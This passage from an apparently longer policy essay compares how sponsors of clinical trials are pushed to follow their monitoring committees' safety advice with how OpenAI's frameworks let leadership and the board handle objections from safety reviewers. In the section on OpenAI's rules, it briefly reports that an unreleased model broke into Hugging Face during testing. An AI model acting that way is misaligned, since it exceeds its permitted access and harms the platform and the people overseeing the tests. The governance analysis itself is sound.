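Lifting a hold takes longer than imposing one. The sponsor has to correct the problem or otherwise satisfy FDA, and FDA has 30 calendar days to reply after the sponsor submits a complete response. In an invented example, FDA imposes a hold by telephone on 1 March, the sponsor sends a complete response on 1 May, and FDA replies on 31 May. The trial has then lost three months, and FDA may still continue the hold. If FDA misses its deadline, the sponsor still may not restart the trial. The sponsor can ask FDA to reconsider the hold. If every trial under the IND stays on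 hold for a year, FDA may make the IND inactive.

FDA can also terminate the IND, which ends every trial under it. eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination* lists as one ground that the sponsor fails to promptly investigate serious unexpected harm and report it to FDA and the investigators. FDA normally proposes the termination and gives the sponsor 30 days to respond. If FDA rejects the response, the sponsor has 10 days to request a hearing. If continuing would pose an immediate and substantial danger, FDA must terminate at once and offer the hearing afterwards.

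FDA does use these powers. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reported a 36% rise in holds since 2014. But FDA also puts trials on hold before they begin, for reasons such as missing safety data, so the increase is weak evidence of how it would treat a sponsor that had ignored its committee.

The sponsor has a legal duty to stop as well. Under eCFR's *§ 312.56 Review of ongoing investigations*, a sponsor that determines its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk must discontinue the trials concerned as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after determining that they should end. A similar rule for medical devices, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a sponsor to end investigations if it determines that an unanticipated effect of the device presents an unreasonable risk.

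The five-day deadline starts when the sponsor itself concludes that the risk is unreasonable, so a committee's recommendation does not trigger it if the sponsor rejects the advice. The deadline therefore mainly speeds up sponsors that already agree with their committees. It may still influence a reluctant sponsor, because sponsors must also review safety evidence as it comes in. After a written warning from independent experts, the sponsor would have to explain why it saw no unreasonable risk.

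EU Regulation 536/2014, the law on drug trials in the European Union, gives national authorities comparable powers, which it calls corrective measures. They may revoke a trial's authorisation, suspend the trial or require the sponsor to change it. The regulation also requires the sponsor and the investigators to take urgent safety measures when an unexpected event is likely to seriously alter the balance of benefit and risk. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of a sponsor that ends one treatment group on its committee's advice. The sponsor can submit the paperwork later, so the need for approval does not justify a delay.

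### What ethics boards can do with little data

Under the US regulation 21 CFR 56.113, an ethics board may suspend or terminate its approval of research that breaks the board's requirements or is linked to unexpected serious harm. It must give its reasons and promptly inform the investigator, the institution and FDA. A board responsible for one hospital can stop the trial only there, but FDA may first learn of the problem from its report. In some EU countries, national law gives ethics committees a larger role during the trial, such as monitoring its risks and benefits and deciding to end it early.

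Without the results by treatment group, an ethics board cannot tell whether the committee or the sponsor is right about the heart attacks. It could ask for those results, but the European Medicines Agency wants both sides to weigh the risk of bias first, because ethics boards often know the hospitals well and may have the power to change the trial locally.

An ethics board can act without settling the scientific question. FDA says that a board may act on information from any appropriate source, including a committee's recommendation to the sponsor. If independent experts who have seen the results want the trial to stop and the sponsor refuses, the board has good reason to ask questions and perhaps to suspend approval in the meantime. If the suspension turns out to be a mistake, the board can lift it.

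This works only if the board knows about the recommendation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires investigators to promptly report to their boards any unanticipated problems involving risk. But investigators may not know that the committee has advised stopping. If a sponsor follows the European warning against giving investigators opposing views, it keeps the dispute from the people who normally inform US ethics boards.

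Sponsors can avoid this problem by writing to the ethics boards directly. FDA allows this and says it may be preferable where one central board covers many sites. It also suggests telling ethics boards whenever the committee has met, even if the committee found nothing wrong. A board that receives regular notices might wonder why one had not arrived. When a trial has dozens of separate boards, however, direct notice means more people know about the dispute, which makes a leak to investigators more likely.

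### When the committee contacts the authorities itself

All the channels so far depend on the sponsor or on investigators who may be uninformed. The committee has the results and a reason to disclose the sponsor's refusal, but it normally communicates only with the sponsor. The European Medicines Agency makes an exception when a regulator has a public health concern and needs more detail before deciding what should happen to a trial. The sponsor should be involved in the request, but the information is best exchanged through the committee so that the trial's staff stay blinded.

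The committee can also contact the ethics committee or the regulator on its own initiative if reconciliation fails. The agency presents this possibility as a reason for the two sides to agree, but it neither requires the committee to contact the authorities nor says how long it should wait first.

The committee's last resort of calling the regulator may matter more than any of the reporting rules, because it works even if the sponsor sincerely believes it has nothing to report. A sponsor that knows the committee could call has to expect a hold even if it says nothing itself. The override rule depends on the chance that a regulator learns of the rejected advice, and a committee willing to call raises that chance considerably. The committee may never have to call, because the sponsor has a reason to settle first.

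US guidance provides less support for such a call. The 2006 text describes contact that FDA initiates. In rare cases, FDA may ask a sponsor to arrange a conversation with the committee, for instance when it is reviewing a drug with a safety problem and another trial of that drug is still running. Sponsors may also put confidentiality terms in their contracts with committee members. These terms are meant to protect the interim results, but a member who wanted to warn FDA might worry about breaching them.

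A charter could remove the doubt by stating that members may contact the regulator and the ethics boards if the sponsor rejects advice to stop. But members could use this right too readily. Once the authorities know about the dispute, they may ask for the results, and then more people learn which treatment seems to be doing better. Requiring members and the sponsor to try to reconcile first, within a short time limit, would reduce this risk without letting the sponsor delay indefinitely. Members would also have to be willing to use the right against a company that selected and paid them.

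### Approval to sell the product

A regulator also has influence over a company because the company needs its approval to sell the product and has to show convincing trial results to get it. US regulations expect well-controlled trials to include measures that minimise bias, and FDA treats the secrecy of interim results as one of those measures. A dispute with the committee puts that secrecy at risk.

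Someone at the sponsor will probably look at the heart attack figures to judge the advice on the diabetes drug. If the trial then continues, the sponsor is no longer blind, and any later change to the design is suspect. The FDA warns that the resulting bias may be impossible to quantify or correct.

FDA therefore looks closely at what the sponsor knew. When a sponsor has seen interim data and uses them to justify changing the trial, the agency will typically ask for the same data. After the trial, it may request the committee's records and the electronic data used in each interim analysis. If a sponsor hid its refusal to follow a committee recommendation, FDA could learn of it from those records while deciding whether to approve the drug. This depends on the committee keeping good records, and at least one experienced committee member opposed keeping minutes of closed sessions.

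In the override rule, this makes continuing less attractive even before any regulator imposes a sanction, because a finished trial with doubtful results is worth less than one with clean ones. The sponsor can limit the damage if the committee releases little data and only managers outside the trial see it. These precautions also make refusing the committee's recommendation less damaging to the sponsor, which is more desirable when the committee is wrong than when it is right.

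Sometimes a sponsor may refuse the committee's advice because it wants approval. If a committee recommends stopping because a drug appears to work, the sponsor may worry that the evidence is too weak to support approval. If the trial stops for benefit before the results cross the planned boundary, it loses the usual protection against a false positive. FDA encourages sponsors to discuss such problems with the agency when planning the trial and again when the committee recommends stopping.

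When a committee advises stopping a trial for harm, the main weakness is that FDA may read the records only after the trial, when more patients have had heart attacks. The threat of a difficult approval review is also weaker for a company with a single drug. If stopping the trial means abandoning that drug, the company has little chance of approval left to protect and may prefer to gamble on better results. A hold can stop such a company even if the threat of a difficult review does not.

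### Trials with no product to approve

Many trials compare surgical methods or treatments that are already in use. Their sponsors are often hospitals or universities that will never apply to sell a product, so they do not have to fear losing an approval. Some of these trials also need no investigational new drug application (IND), so FDA has none to put on hold. Funders and ethics boards then have to provide more of the pressure to follow the committee's recommendations.

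A Dutch cancer trial called CAIRO6 shows how a protocol can help them do so. Rovers, Bakkers and colleagues (2019) describe the trial in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*. It is for people whose bowel cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. All of them have surgery combined with heated chemotherapy inside the abdomen, and half also receive drug treatment before and after the operation. The sponsor is a hospital in Eindhoven, and the plan was to enrol 358 patients.

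The monitoring committee consists of a surgeon, a cancer physician and a statistician, all independent of the sponsor. It reviews the results after 80, 160 and 240 patients have completed treatment. Under the protocol, the trial ends at the first review if fewer than half the patients in the group receiving the extra drugs complete their surgery, or if major complications are at least 20% more common in that group than in the other.

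In the CAIRO6 trial, the monitoring committee advises the steering committee after each review, and the steering committee makes the final decision. The steering committee must send the monitoring committee's reports to the ethics committee and report when it does not follow all or part of the advice. The European Medicines Agency only advises sponsors to give such notice, but the CAIRO6 protocol, which the ethics committee approved, requires it.

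The ethics committee receives every report, so it can compare the monitoring committee's advice with what happens next, even if the steering committee forgets to mention a refusal. It also learns of partial refusals, such as a decision to keep enrolling patients while adopting a new safety check. The organisers do not have to decide first whether a disagreement is serious enough to report. Because the notice goes to the ethics committee, the investigators do not have to hear two opposing recommendations.

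Rovers and colleagues give no deadline for the notice, do not require the steering committee to explain its refusal, and do not say how the ethics committee should respond. If the notice took months to arrive, patients could meanwhile undergo the treatment that worried the monitoring committee. A stricter clause could require notice and reasons within a few days. If the monitoring committee had advised stopping for harm, the clause could also suspend enrolment until the ethics committee replied.

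CAIRO6 is also an easy case. The trial had one central ethics committee, although each hospital also had its own review board and the Dutch national authority had approved the trial. The sponsor had no product to protect, and the drug company Roche gave a grant but had no role in the design or analysis. A commercial sponsor would have more reason to resist the clause, and a trial in many countries would have more ethics committees to notify. Still, the clause takes very little work to follow, since the reports already exist and somebody only has to send them. The ethics committee also learns that the people who saw the results advised something other than what the sponsor chose, which is the fact it most needs and is least able to discover alone.

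## Liability and public exposure as reasons to follow the advice

A clinical hold can stop a trial within a day, whereas a lawsuit may take years. A sponsor still has to consider lawsuits when it receives its monitoring committee's advice, because injured patients may later use that advice as evidence. No well-known ruling seems to have depended on a sponsor's refusal to follow such advice, so the threat of a lawsuit comes mostly from what sponsors and their lawyers expect a court to do.

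### What a written warning changes in court

Suppose the sponsor of the diabetes trial rejects advice to stop, and a participant taking the drug then has a heart attack and sues. In the United States she would probably claim negligence, meaning that the sponsor failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. If the committee had never warned the sponsor, it could reply that diabetes itself causes heart attacks and that blinding kept it from seeing the extra ones in the drug group. That reply is much weaker if independent experts had told the sponsor about them in writing before her heart attack.

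A trial participant might also claim that the sponsor failed to warn her. She joined based on a consent form, and if the sponsor learns of a new danger but doesn't update the form, she continues without information she needs. Advice to add a warning is easy to follow, so refusing it would be especially hard to explain to a jury.

Courts can punish a defendant by adding punitive damages to compensation, but they generally require more than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. Patients often struggle to prove what a company knew, and a dated letter makes it much easier to do so.

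Under the override rule, the letter raises the expected cost of continuing the trial. Suppose the sponsor of a dangerous trial would have a 20% chance of losing $500 million in lawsuits if nobody had warned it. If it had rejected a written warning, it would have a 50% chance of losing $800 million, including punitive damages. With these invented figures, its expected loss rises from $100 million to $400 million, although the drug is equally dangerous in both cases.

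A sponsor that is sued after rejecting a monitoring committee's advice can still defend itself by showing that it took the advice seriously and had good reasons to disagree. The written justification that European guidance asks for could help it do this.

A recommendation to continue can also protect a sponsor in court, because the sponsor can say that independent experts saw the results and found no reason to stop. This defence depends on the committee's independence. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, recalls that the chair of the committee for one important trial of the painkiller Vioxx had substantial financial ties to the drug's manufacturer. She thinks the discovery strengthened suspicions that he had not judged the safety data rigorously enough. A sponsor that wants this defence therefore has a reason to choose members it cannot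 influence.

### What the advice caused in the Vioxx case

Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999, and annual sales eventually passed $2.5 billion. In March 2000 the VIGOR trial found more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen probably protected the heart. It was still defending the drug on 7 September 2004, when it faxed Australian doctors a letter to reassure them, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*.

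Merck was also running APPROVe, a trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo to see whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. On 23 September 2004, Merck learned that the trial's external safety board recommended ending it. Of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 45 had suffered a cardiovascular event (3.5%), compared with 25 of the 1,299 on placebo (1.9%). The difference had begun to appear only after 18 months of treatment.

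In PBS's *Merck CEO Ray Gilmartin*, Merck's chief executive recounts that his head of research reviewed the data the next morning. Merck called the FDA on 27 September, showed officials the results on 28 September and withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September. Gilmartin expected to lose $700 million to $750 million in revenue in the following quarter alone. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* reported that Merck's shares fell 27% on the day of the announcement.

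The board's advice explains the end of the trial better than it explains the withdrawal of Vioxx. The board recommended stopping APPROVe, but Merck decided on its own to stop selling the drug, citing the nature of the events and the availability of other treatments. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told the Senate Finance Committee that the APPROVe data were the first to show a difference between Vioxx and placebo. Merck could no longer attribute the difference to naproxen. If the board had sent the same figures without a recommendation, Merck would have had nearly as much reason to withdraw the drug.

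The board probably mattered mainly for timing. It could see results that Merck could not, and it reported them while the trial was still running. The trial was close to its planned end, so Merck would have learned the same thing fairly soon without a board. But from 23 September Merck could no longer claim ignorance. Gilmartin estimated that about two million people were taking Vioxx. If Merck had kept selling it, any of them who had a heart attack after that date could have asked why. Gilmartin says he told his head of research to think only of patient safety. That may well be true, but safety and legal caution were both reasons to make the same decision, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

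Despite its quick response, Merck faced more than 14,200 lawsuits by September 2006 and had won four and lost four of those that had gone to trial, according to Claims Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006). In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US claims.

Merck had followed its safety board's advice. It paid that sum over patients' allegations that it had known of the risk for years and had recklessly kept selling the drug. An inquiry into the same question, commissioned by Merck's directors, cleared the company's managers, but an outside securities lawyer in the Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* doubted that a company's own lawyers could be impartial. A drug company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that if disputed evidence that a company knew of a risk can cost it billions, rejecting a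 recommendation to stop a trial would be worse.

### The committee's own risk of being sued

Committee members can face lawsuits too. Injured participants may say that the committee should have stopped the trial sooner, and investors may say that it wrongly ended the trial of a good drug. Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017), in *Data monitoring committees*, report that few committees have faced litigation, but that over the previous decade several members had been sued or had to give depositions (sworn statements for a lawsuit). They rely on personal communications for this. Some of Ellenberg's colleagues were consulted in such cases, all of which ended in confidential settlements. This secrecy makes it hard for members to judge their risk and for insurers to price policies.

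*The child and adolescent psychiatry trials network (CAPTN)* reports that lawsuits against monitoring board members are rare and, to its authors' knowledge, have never succeeded, but that the risk of being sued still makes it harder to recruit members.

One remedy is an indemnity, a promise by the sponsor to pay a member's legal costs and damages. *Liability issues for data monitoring committee members* (DeMets, Fleming and colleagues, 2004) found that company contracts sometimes protected only the sponsor, and that members of committees for government trials typically signed no agreement. It proposed standard wording, and a later article, *Data Monitoring Committees* (Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets, 2018), includes a similar template. Under the later template, the sponsor covers claims from third parties unless a court finds gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. Ordinary negligence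 stays covered because almost any disputed judgement could be called negligent.

Companies increasingly offer monitoring committee members protection against liability, but often only to members who ask. Some contracts require members to indemnify the sponsor. Others cover members only if they use the sponsor's lawyers, whose first duty, as Ellenberg points out, is to the company. For trials sponsored by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), federal law forbids the government to indemnify people it does not employ, though some NIH institutes arrange cover through contractors.

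Fear of lawsuits could distort advice in either direction. Members who worry about injured patients may recommend stopping on weak evidence. In the HIV trial whose large early difference later disappeared, a committee anxious about lawsuits might have stopped the trial and drawn the wrong conclusion. Members who worry more about investors may recommend a milder change than they think necessary. They may also follow the charter when they should depart from it, because a plaintiff could use the departure against them.

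Some experts on the 2017 panel thought that full indemnity might encourage committees to take excessive risks. Most disagreed and compared indemnity to car insurance, which covers negligent drivers without making them noticeably more reckless. The majority's view seems right, because a committee member gains little from recklessness and has a professional reputation to lose. The comparison is imperfect, though, since careless drivers can also be hurt and pay higher premiums afterwards.

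The template indemnity excludes claims brought by the sponsor itself, a gap that matters more when the sponsor overrides a recommendation. The sponsor could sue a member who publicly disclosed the rejected recommendation for breach of confidentiality, and the member would have to pay for the defence. The indemnity makes it safer to give unwelcome advice, but does little to protect a member who reveals that the sponsor ignored it.

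### A public complaint about AstraZeneca

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large US trial. Late that day, the trial's monitoring board complained to the company and to two US government bodies, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), because it was concerned that the company had used outdated information. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reports that the board's letter put the vaccine's efficacy at about 69% to 74%.

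NIAID made the complaint public shortly after midnight. Its statement, reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, urged AstraZeneca to review the figures with the board and publish accurate ones as quickly as possible. The company agreed the same day, and on 25 March it announced a revised figure of 76%.

The public complaint led to a correction in three days, far faster than any lawsuit could, but it also risked harm out of proportion to the error. The revised figure was only three percentage points below the original and slightly above the board's range, yet the dispute invited doubt about a vaccine that NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, still considered likely to be very good, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*.

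The board was disputing a press release, so the case does not show how a company would react to public pressure to end a trial. The board also had unusual help from a government institute that was involved in the trial and willing to publish the complaint under its own name. In most company trials, members would have to speak for themselves, but their confidentiality agreements often last well beyond the trial. For disputes over what a sponsor tells the public, Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets suggest a mediator, trusted by both sides, who would hear them and give an opinion on what information to release. The sponsor could still reject that opinion, so the arrangement relies on the sponsor wanting to protect its reputation.

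### Investigators and journals

A sponsor also needs the cooperation of the doctors who run its trial. The sponsor of the LIGHT trial, which tested the heart safety of an obesity drug in about 9,000 people, lost the confidence of its doctors. FDA had approved the drug based on early results, on the understanding that the trial would continue and its later results would stay confidential. The monitoring committee had recommended the same, but the sponsor published the early results in a financial filing about a patent.

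Those results were misleading. In the first period, 35 people on the drug and 59 on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. In the second, 55 people on the drug and 43 on placebo did, reversing the apparent benefit. After the sponsor's disclosure, the steering committee recommended ending the trial, and the sponsor agreed. The final totals were 119 and 124, too few to settle the safety question reliably, and the FDA concluded that the sponsor would need to run a new trial.

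The LIGHT sponsor went against its monitoring committee and lost the trial as a result. But the drug was already on sale, so the sponsor lost less than a company still waiting for approval would have. Individual investigators may also leave if they hear of a dispute, but that threat is weaker while the sponsor keeps the dispute private.

Journals become involved later still. Many medical journals use CONSORT, a reporting checklist that includes explaining interim analyses and why a trial ended. Editors can ask further questions if the account looks odd. *Don't Mess with the DSMB* (Drazen and Wood, 2010), an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned against interfering with monitoring boards. A sponsor that wants doctors to prescribe its drug has reason to care what the editors of such journals think, but a sponsor that has abandoned the drug may not need to publish at all.

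### How far liability can be relied on

Liability is slow. Merck settled three years after it withdrew Vioxx, but trial participants need protection within days. A company with a single drug may also have too little money to pay large damages. Since it cannot lose more than it owns, it may gamble on the drug even when the expected harm to patients is greater than the expected profit.

Proving causation is another obstacle. If the patients on Vioxx in APPROVe had suffered events at the placebo rate, about 25 would have had one instead of 45, so the drug accounts for roughly 20 of the 45 events, or 45%. US civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, and on these figures alone an average patient would fall just short. Someone who had taken the drug for more than 18 months would have a stronger case, because the excess appeared after that point.

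The threat of liability also depends on how many people could sue. Merck was sued over a drug sold to millions of people, while an experimental drug may have reached only a few hundred or a few thousand. Liability is therefore likely to deter a sponsor most once its product is on sale. This partly makes up for FDA's loss of leverage at that stage, when it can no longer withhold approval.

A more troubling objection is that the threat of lawsuits may discourage sponsors from seeking written advice. They could ask for warnings by telephone, or avoid appointing a committee where the rules do not require one. Both tactics offer limited protection. Merck received its warning about APPROVe by telephone, yet the date is public, and lawyers can question committee members under oath. A sponsor that ran a dangerous trial without a committee would have to explain why it had ignored FDA's guidance.

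Sponsors can discourage committees from writing down their reasons. If a committee issues a one-line recommendation and keeps no minutes, a court can learn when it objected but little about how serious the danger looked. The sponsor also has less to go on when deciding whether the advice is right. A rule like the one in the CAIRO6 protocol, under which the ethics committee receives every monitoring report, would at least stop a sponsor from keeping the advice to itself.

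## Who decides at AI developers when safety reviewers object

A trial sponsor that rejects its monitoring committee's advice must contend with regulators, ethics boards and courts, none of which it controls. When safety reviewers at an AI developer object to releasing a model, the developer itself sets most of the rules for settling the disagreement. It publishes these rules in a safety framework, which also explains how it assesses severe risks from its models and decides on safeguards and release. OpenAI's framework describes who advises, who decides and who may intervene afterwards. Other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, have their own frameworks, which may divide these powers differently.

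### The rules in force at OpenAI

The current text appears to be version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was replacing it. One unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI thought that another, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking. But OpenAI still applied the framework in *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September, and linked to its announcement of the 2025 version. No replacement seems to have come out since.

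In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) called its April 2025 framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI refers readers to that earlier framework for detail on who decides, so they still need to consult a short appendix there to learn whether leadership can overrule the reviewers.

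Leadership also controls changes to that appendix. The reviewers comment on proposed amendments, and leadership then decides, as it does on their other recommendations.

### From test results to a decision

The 2025 framework covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The framework concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

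Suppose a new model can give beginners real help in making a known biological weapon, which would put it at the High threshold. Staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees from different parts of OpenAI, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for deeper tests before deciding. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.

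The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants the group's proposals to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible. For example, if the members find that users can too easily trick the model into answering forbidden questions, they might recommend offering it only to vetted laboratories.

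That recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so members cannot block a release by withholding their advice.

OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they are sufficient. It is unclear whether leadership can replace the group's finding that they are not with its own. If it can, releasing the weapons-capable model to everyone would comply with OpenAI's rule. If it cannot, the release would break the rule, whoever made the decision. The clause on final decisions suggests that it can. The stricter reading still has some practical value, because any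 employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate.

The group itself approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. These powers affect which risks OpenAI examines, but do not let the group stop a release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes the process more loosely than the 2025 framework does. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, but writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, the group reviews every covered release. The two texts are compatible if "may" simply allows for decisions outside the framework, such as minor ones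 made during research. If OpenAI now treats the group's review of a major release as optional, the group has lost even its right to advise. The first reading is more likely because a post does not amend the framework, but the rewritten framework should settle the matter.

### Reviewers who work for the decision-maker

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. Leadership can therefore replace a difficult member without dismissing them, by waiting for the term to end. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a chair could settle a disagreement among members before leadership hears of it. OpenAI promises to record the group's decision and reasoning, but does not mention dissenting opinions.

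Trial sponsors also generally choose and pay their reviewers, but monitoring committee members have careers elsewhere, usually at a hospital or university. Members of OpenAI's group depend on the company for their salary and promotion, and often for shares whose value may rise with a successful release. They can still object, but they have more to lose by doing so than committee members do. OpenAI lets the group decide whether to seek independent expert opinions, which could strengthen an objection.

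The reviewers also depend on other employees for their evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing these risks. OpenAI disputes the report.

A larger difference from clinical trials is that OpenAI's leadership is not blinded. A monitoring committee has real authority partly because the sponsor cannot see the results by treatment group. OpenAI's chief executive can read everything the Safety Advisory Group reads and can discuss the model with the people who built it. In the earlier example built on Aghion and Tirole's model, a blinded sponsor had a 5% chance of knowing the best option and its committee had a 90% chance, so the committee's proposal decided the outcome 85.5% of the time. If OpenAI's leadership had an 80% chance and its reviewers had a 90% chance (both figures are invented), the reviewers'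 proposal would decide the outcome only 18% of the time.

This probably understates the group's influence on routine releases. OpenAI updates its models often, and a chief executive cannot study every report, so leadership may simply accept the group's recommendations. But leadership will look hardest at the most important models, which it also has the most to gain from releasing. The reviewers are therefore likely to have the least real authority over those models, even though their objections matter most there.

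### What leadership has to put in writing

The Safety Advisory Group has to give OpenAI's leadership reasons for its recommendations, but leadership doesn't have to explain to the group why it rejects them. OpenAI keeps the reports and the group's decision on file, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could discover an override by comparing the summary with what OpenAI released.

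The public would have a harder time finding out that reviewers had objected. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its reasoning for the release and any other decisive context. It may shorten or redact this to protect safety or intellectual property. If leadership released the model in the example to everyone, it would have to explain why it considered the release acceptable, but it could omit that its reviewers wanted to restrict access.

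The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to requiring leadership to explain an override. Under it, OpenAI documents why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that judgement, so leadership cannot accept a risk without creating a written record that the board might later read. It also covers less extreme harm than the 2025 framework, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

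However, the required justification concerns the risk rather than the disagreement about it. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the justification only "as available and appropriate", alongside advice from outside experts. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the newer document omits the clauses that made the group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. European trial guidance is more specific, since under it a sponsor should justify rejecting a committee's recommendation.

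### How much power the board has

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's board may reverse a decision by leadership or order a different course "where necessary". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. The framework does not require OpenAI to wait for the board or the committee before a release.

Other accounts give the committee more power. The Decoder reported in 2024 that the committee and the full board could together delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. UNB reported that the committee's four members had the authority to halt the release of any model deemed unsafe, drawing on an Associated Press interview with its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Not For Private Gain says the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" under conditions that two state attorneys general obtained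 when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Kolter has testified in court about a "final review" of models and about two formal requests for a delay.

An approval right would mean that OpenAI has to wait for the committee's approval before releasing a model. But OpenAI has not published the document that defines the committee's authority or explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions. For example, a right to approve a model's public release might not cover the decision to keep training it.

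The framework also predates the company's present structure. Since October 2025, OpenAI has had a nonprofit foundation and a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission), each with its own board. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, but the framework's 2025 text refers to a single "OpenAI Board of Directors", so it is not obvious which of the two boards can now reverse decisions. In the European Union, a third board, at OpenAI Ireland, oversees risk under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

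### Why a power to reverse is weaker than a required approval

If the board can reverse a release but doesn't have to approve it, the release goes ahead unless directors learn of the reviewers' objection, examine it in time and are willing to overrule the chief executive. If the release needs the board's approval, leadership must bring it to the directors and wait for their decision. An evenly split board would therefore block a release only if board approval is required.

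Invented figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose leadership wrongly rejects the reviewers' advice. The board has an 80% chance of hearing about it before release, a 60% chance of then reaching the right conclusion in time, and a 70% chance of acting on that conclusion. It would prevent the release 34% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7). If the release needs the board's approval, the board always hears about it. Its chance of reaching the right conclusion might rise to 90% because it has more time, and its chance of acting might rise to 80% because withholding approval is easier than reversing a decision. It would then prevent the release 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8).

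The board may not always hear about the dispute, because leadership could ask for approval without mentioning the objection. An approval rule works best if the reviewers' own recommendation goes to the directors. OpenAI seems to have moved away from this. Under its first framework, from December 2023, the advisory group was to send its recommendations to both the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by The Edge Singapore. In the 2025 version, recommendations go to leadership. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports, but directors may not know that there is a report worth asking for. The Decoder reported that senior management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Those briefings help, but the directors would have to question a decision made by the same managers who brief them.

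Directors also have to understand what they receive. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that he hopes to contribute expertise to its oversight of risk management. He could well help the committee recognise a weak safety argument. However, *Not For Private Gain* notes that the members serve part-time and that there is no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company.

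OpenAI's board may reverse a release too late to prevent harm. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but attackers may already have used it. If OpenAI publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can copy them and OpenAI cannot take them back. A dangerous model can also cause harm during training or testing, before there is a release to reverse.

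The directors may hesitate even when they know enough and have time. Reversing a decision means telling the chief executive, publicly or privately, that his judgement on a major product was unsafe. OpenAI's board ousted Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. That dispute was not about a safety reviewer's recommendation, but it gives later directors reason to be cautious about opposing the chief executive. Most directors also have responsibilities to both the nonprofit and the company. According to Not For Private Gain, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board in early September 2026.

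*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, contains a possible reply to all this: in theory, someone who can overrule every decision is really the one deciding. A chief executive who expects the board to reverse the decision will not bother to override the reviewers. In the same way, a monitoring committee's ability to call the regulator may have an effect even if the committee never calls. The board's power works this way only if the chief executive believes that the board will notice and act. The commentary asks how to ensure that directors feel able to use that power.

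Its preferred remedy is to give all four bodies in the process a veto, so that a risky release needs everyone's agreement. It also objects that the framework treats decisions to proceed and to halt alike, since the board may reverse leadership's decision either to release a model or to hold it back. The powers that outside bodies have over a clinical trial, by contrast, mostly favor stopping it.

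If part-time directors had to approve every update, they would either delay many harmless ones or start signing without reading. Directors who sign without reading would have only formal authority, like the executives in Aghion and Tirole who rubber-stamp projects. Limiting the requirement to models that reach High or Critical, or to cases where leadership has rejected its reviewers' advice, would leave far fewer decisions to review, but it would still miss cases in which the reviewers softened their advice to avoid a dispute.

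### The case for letting leadership decide

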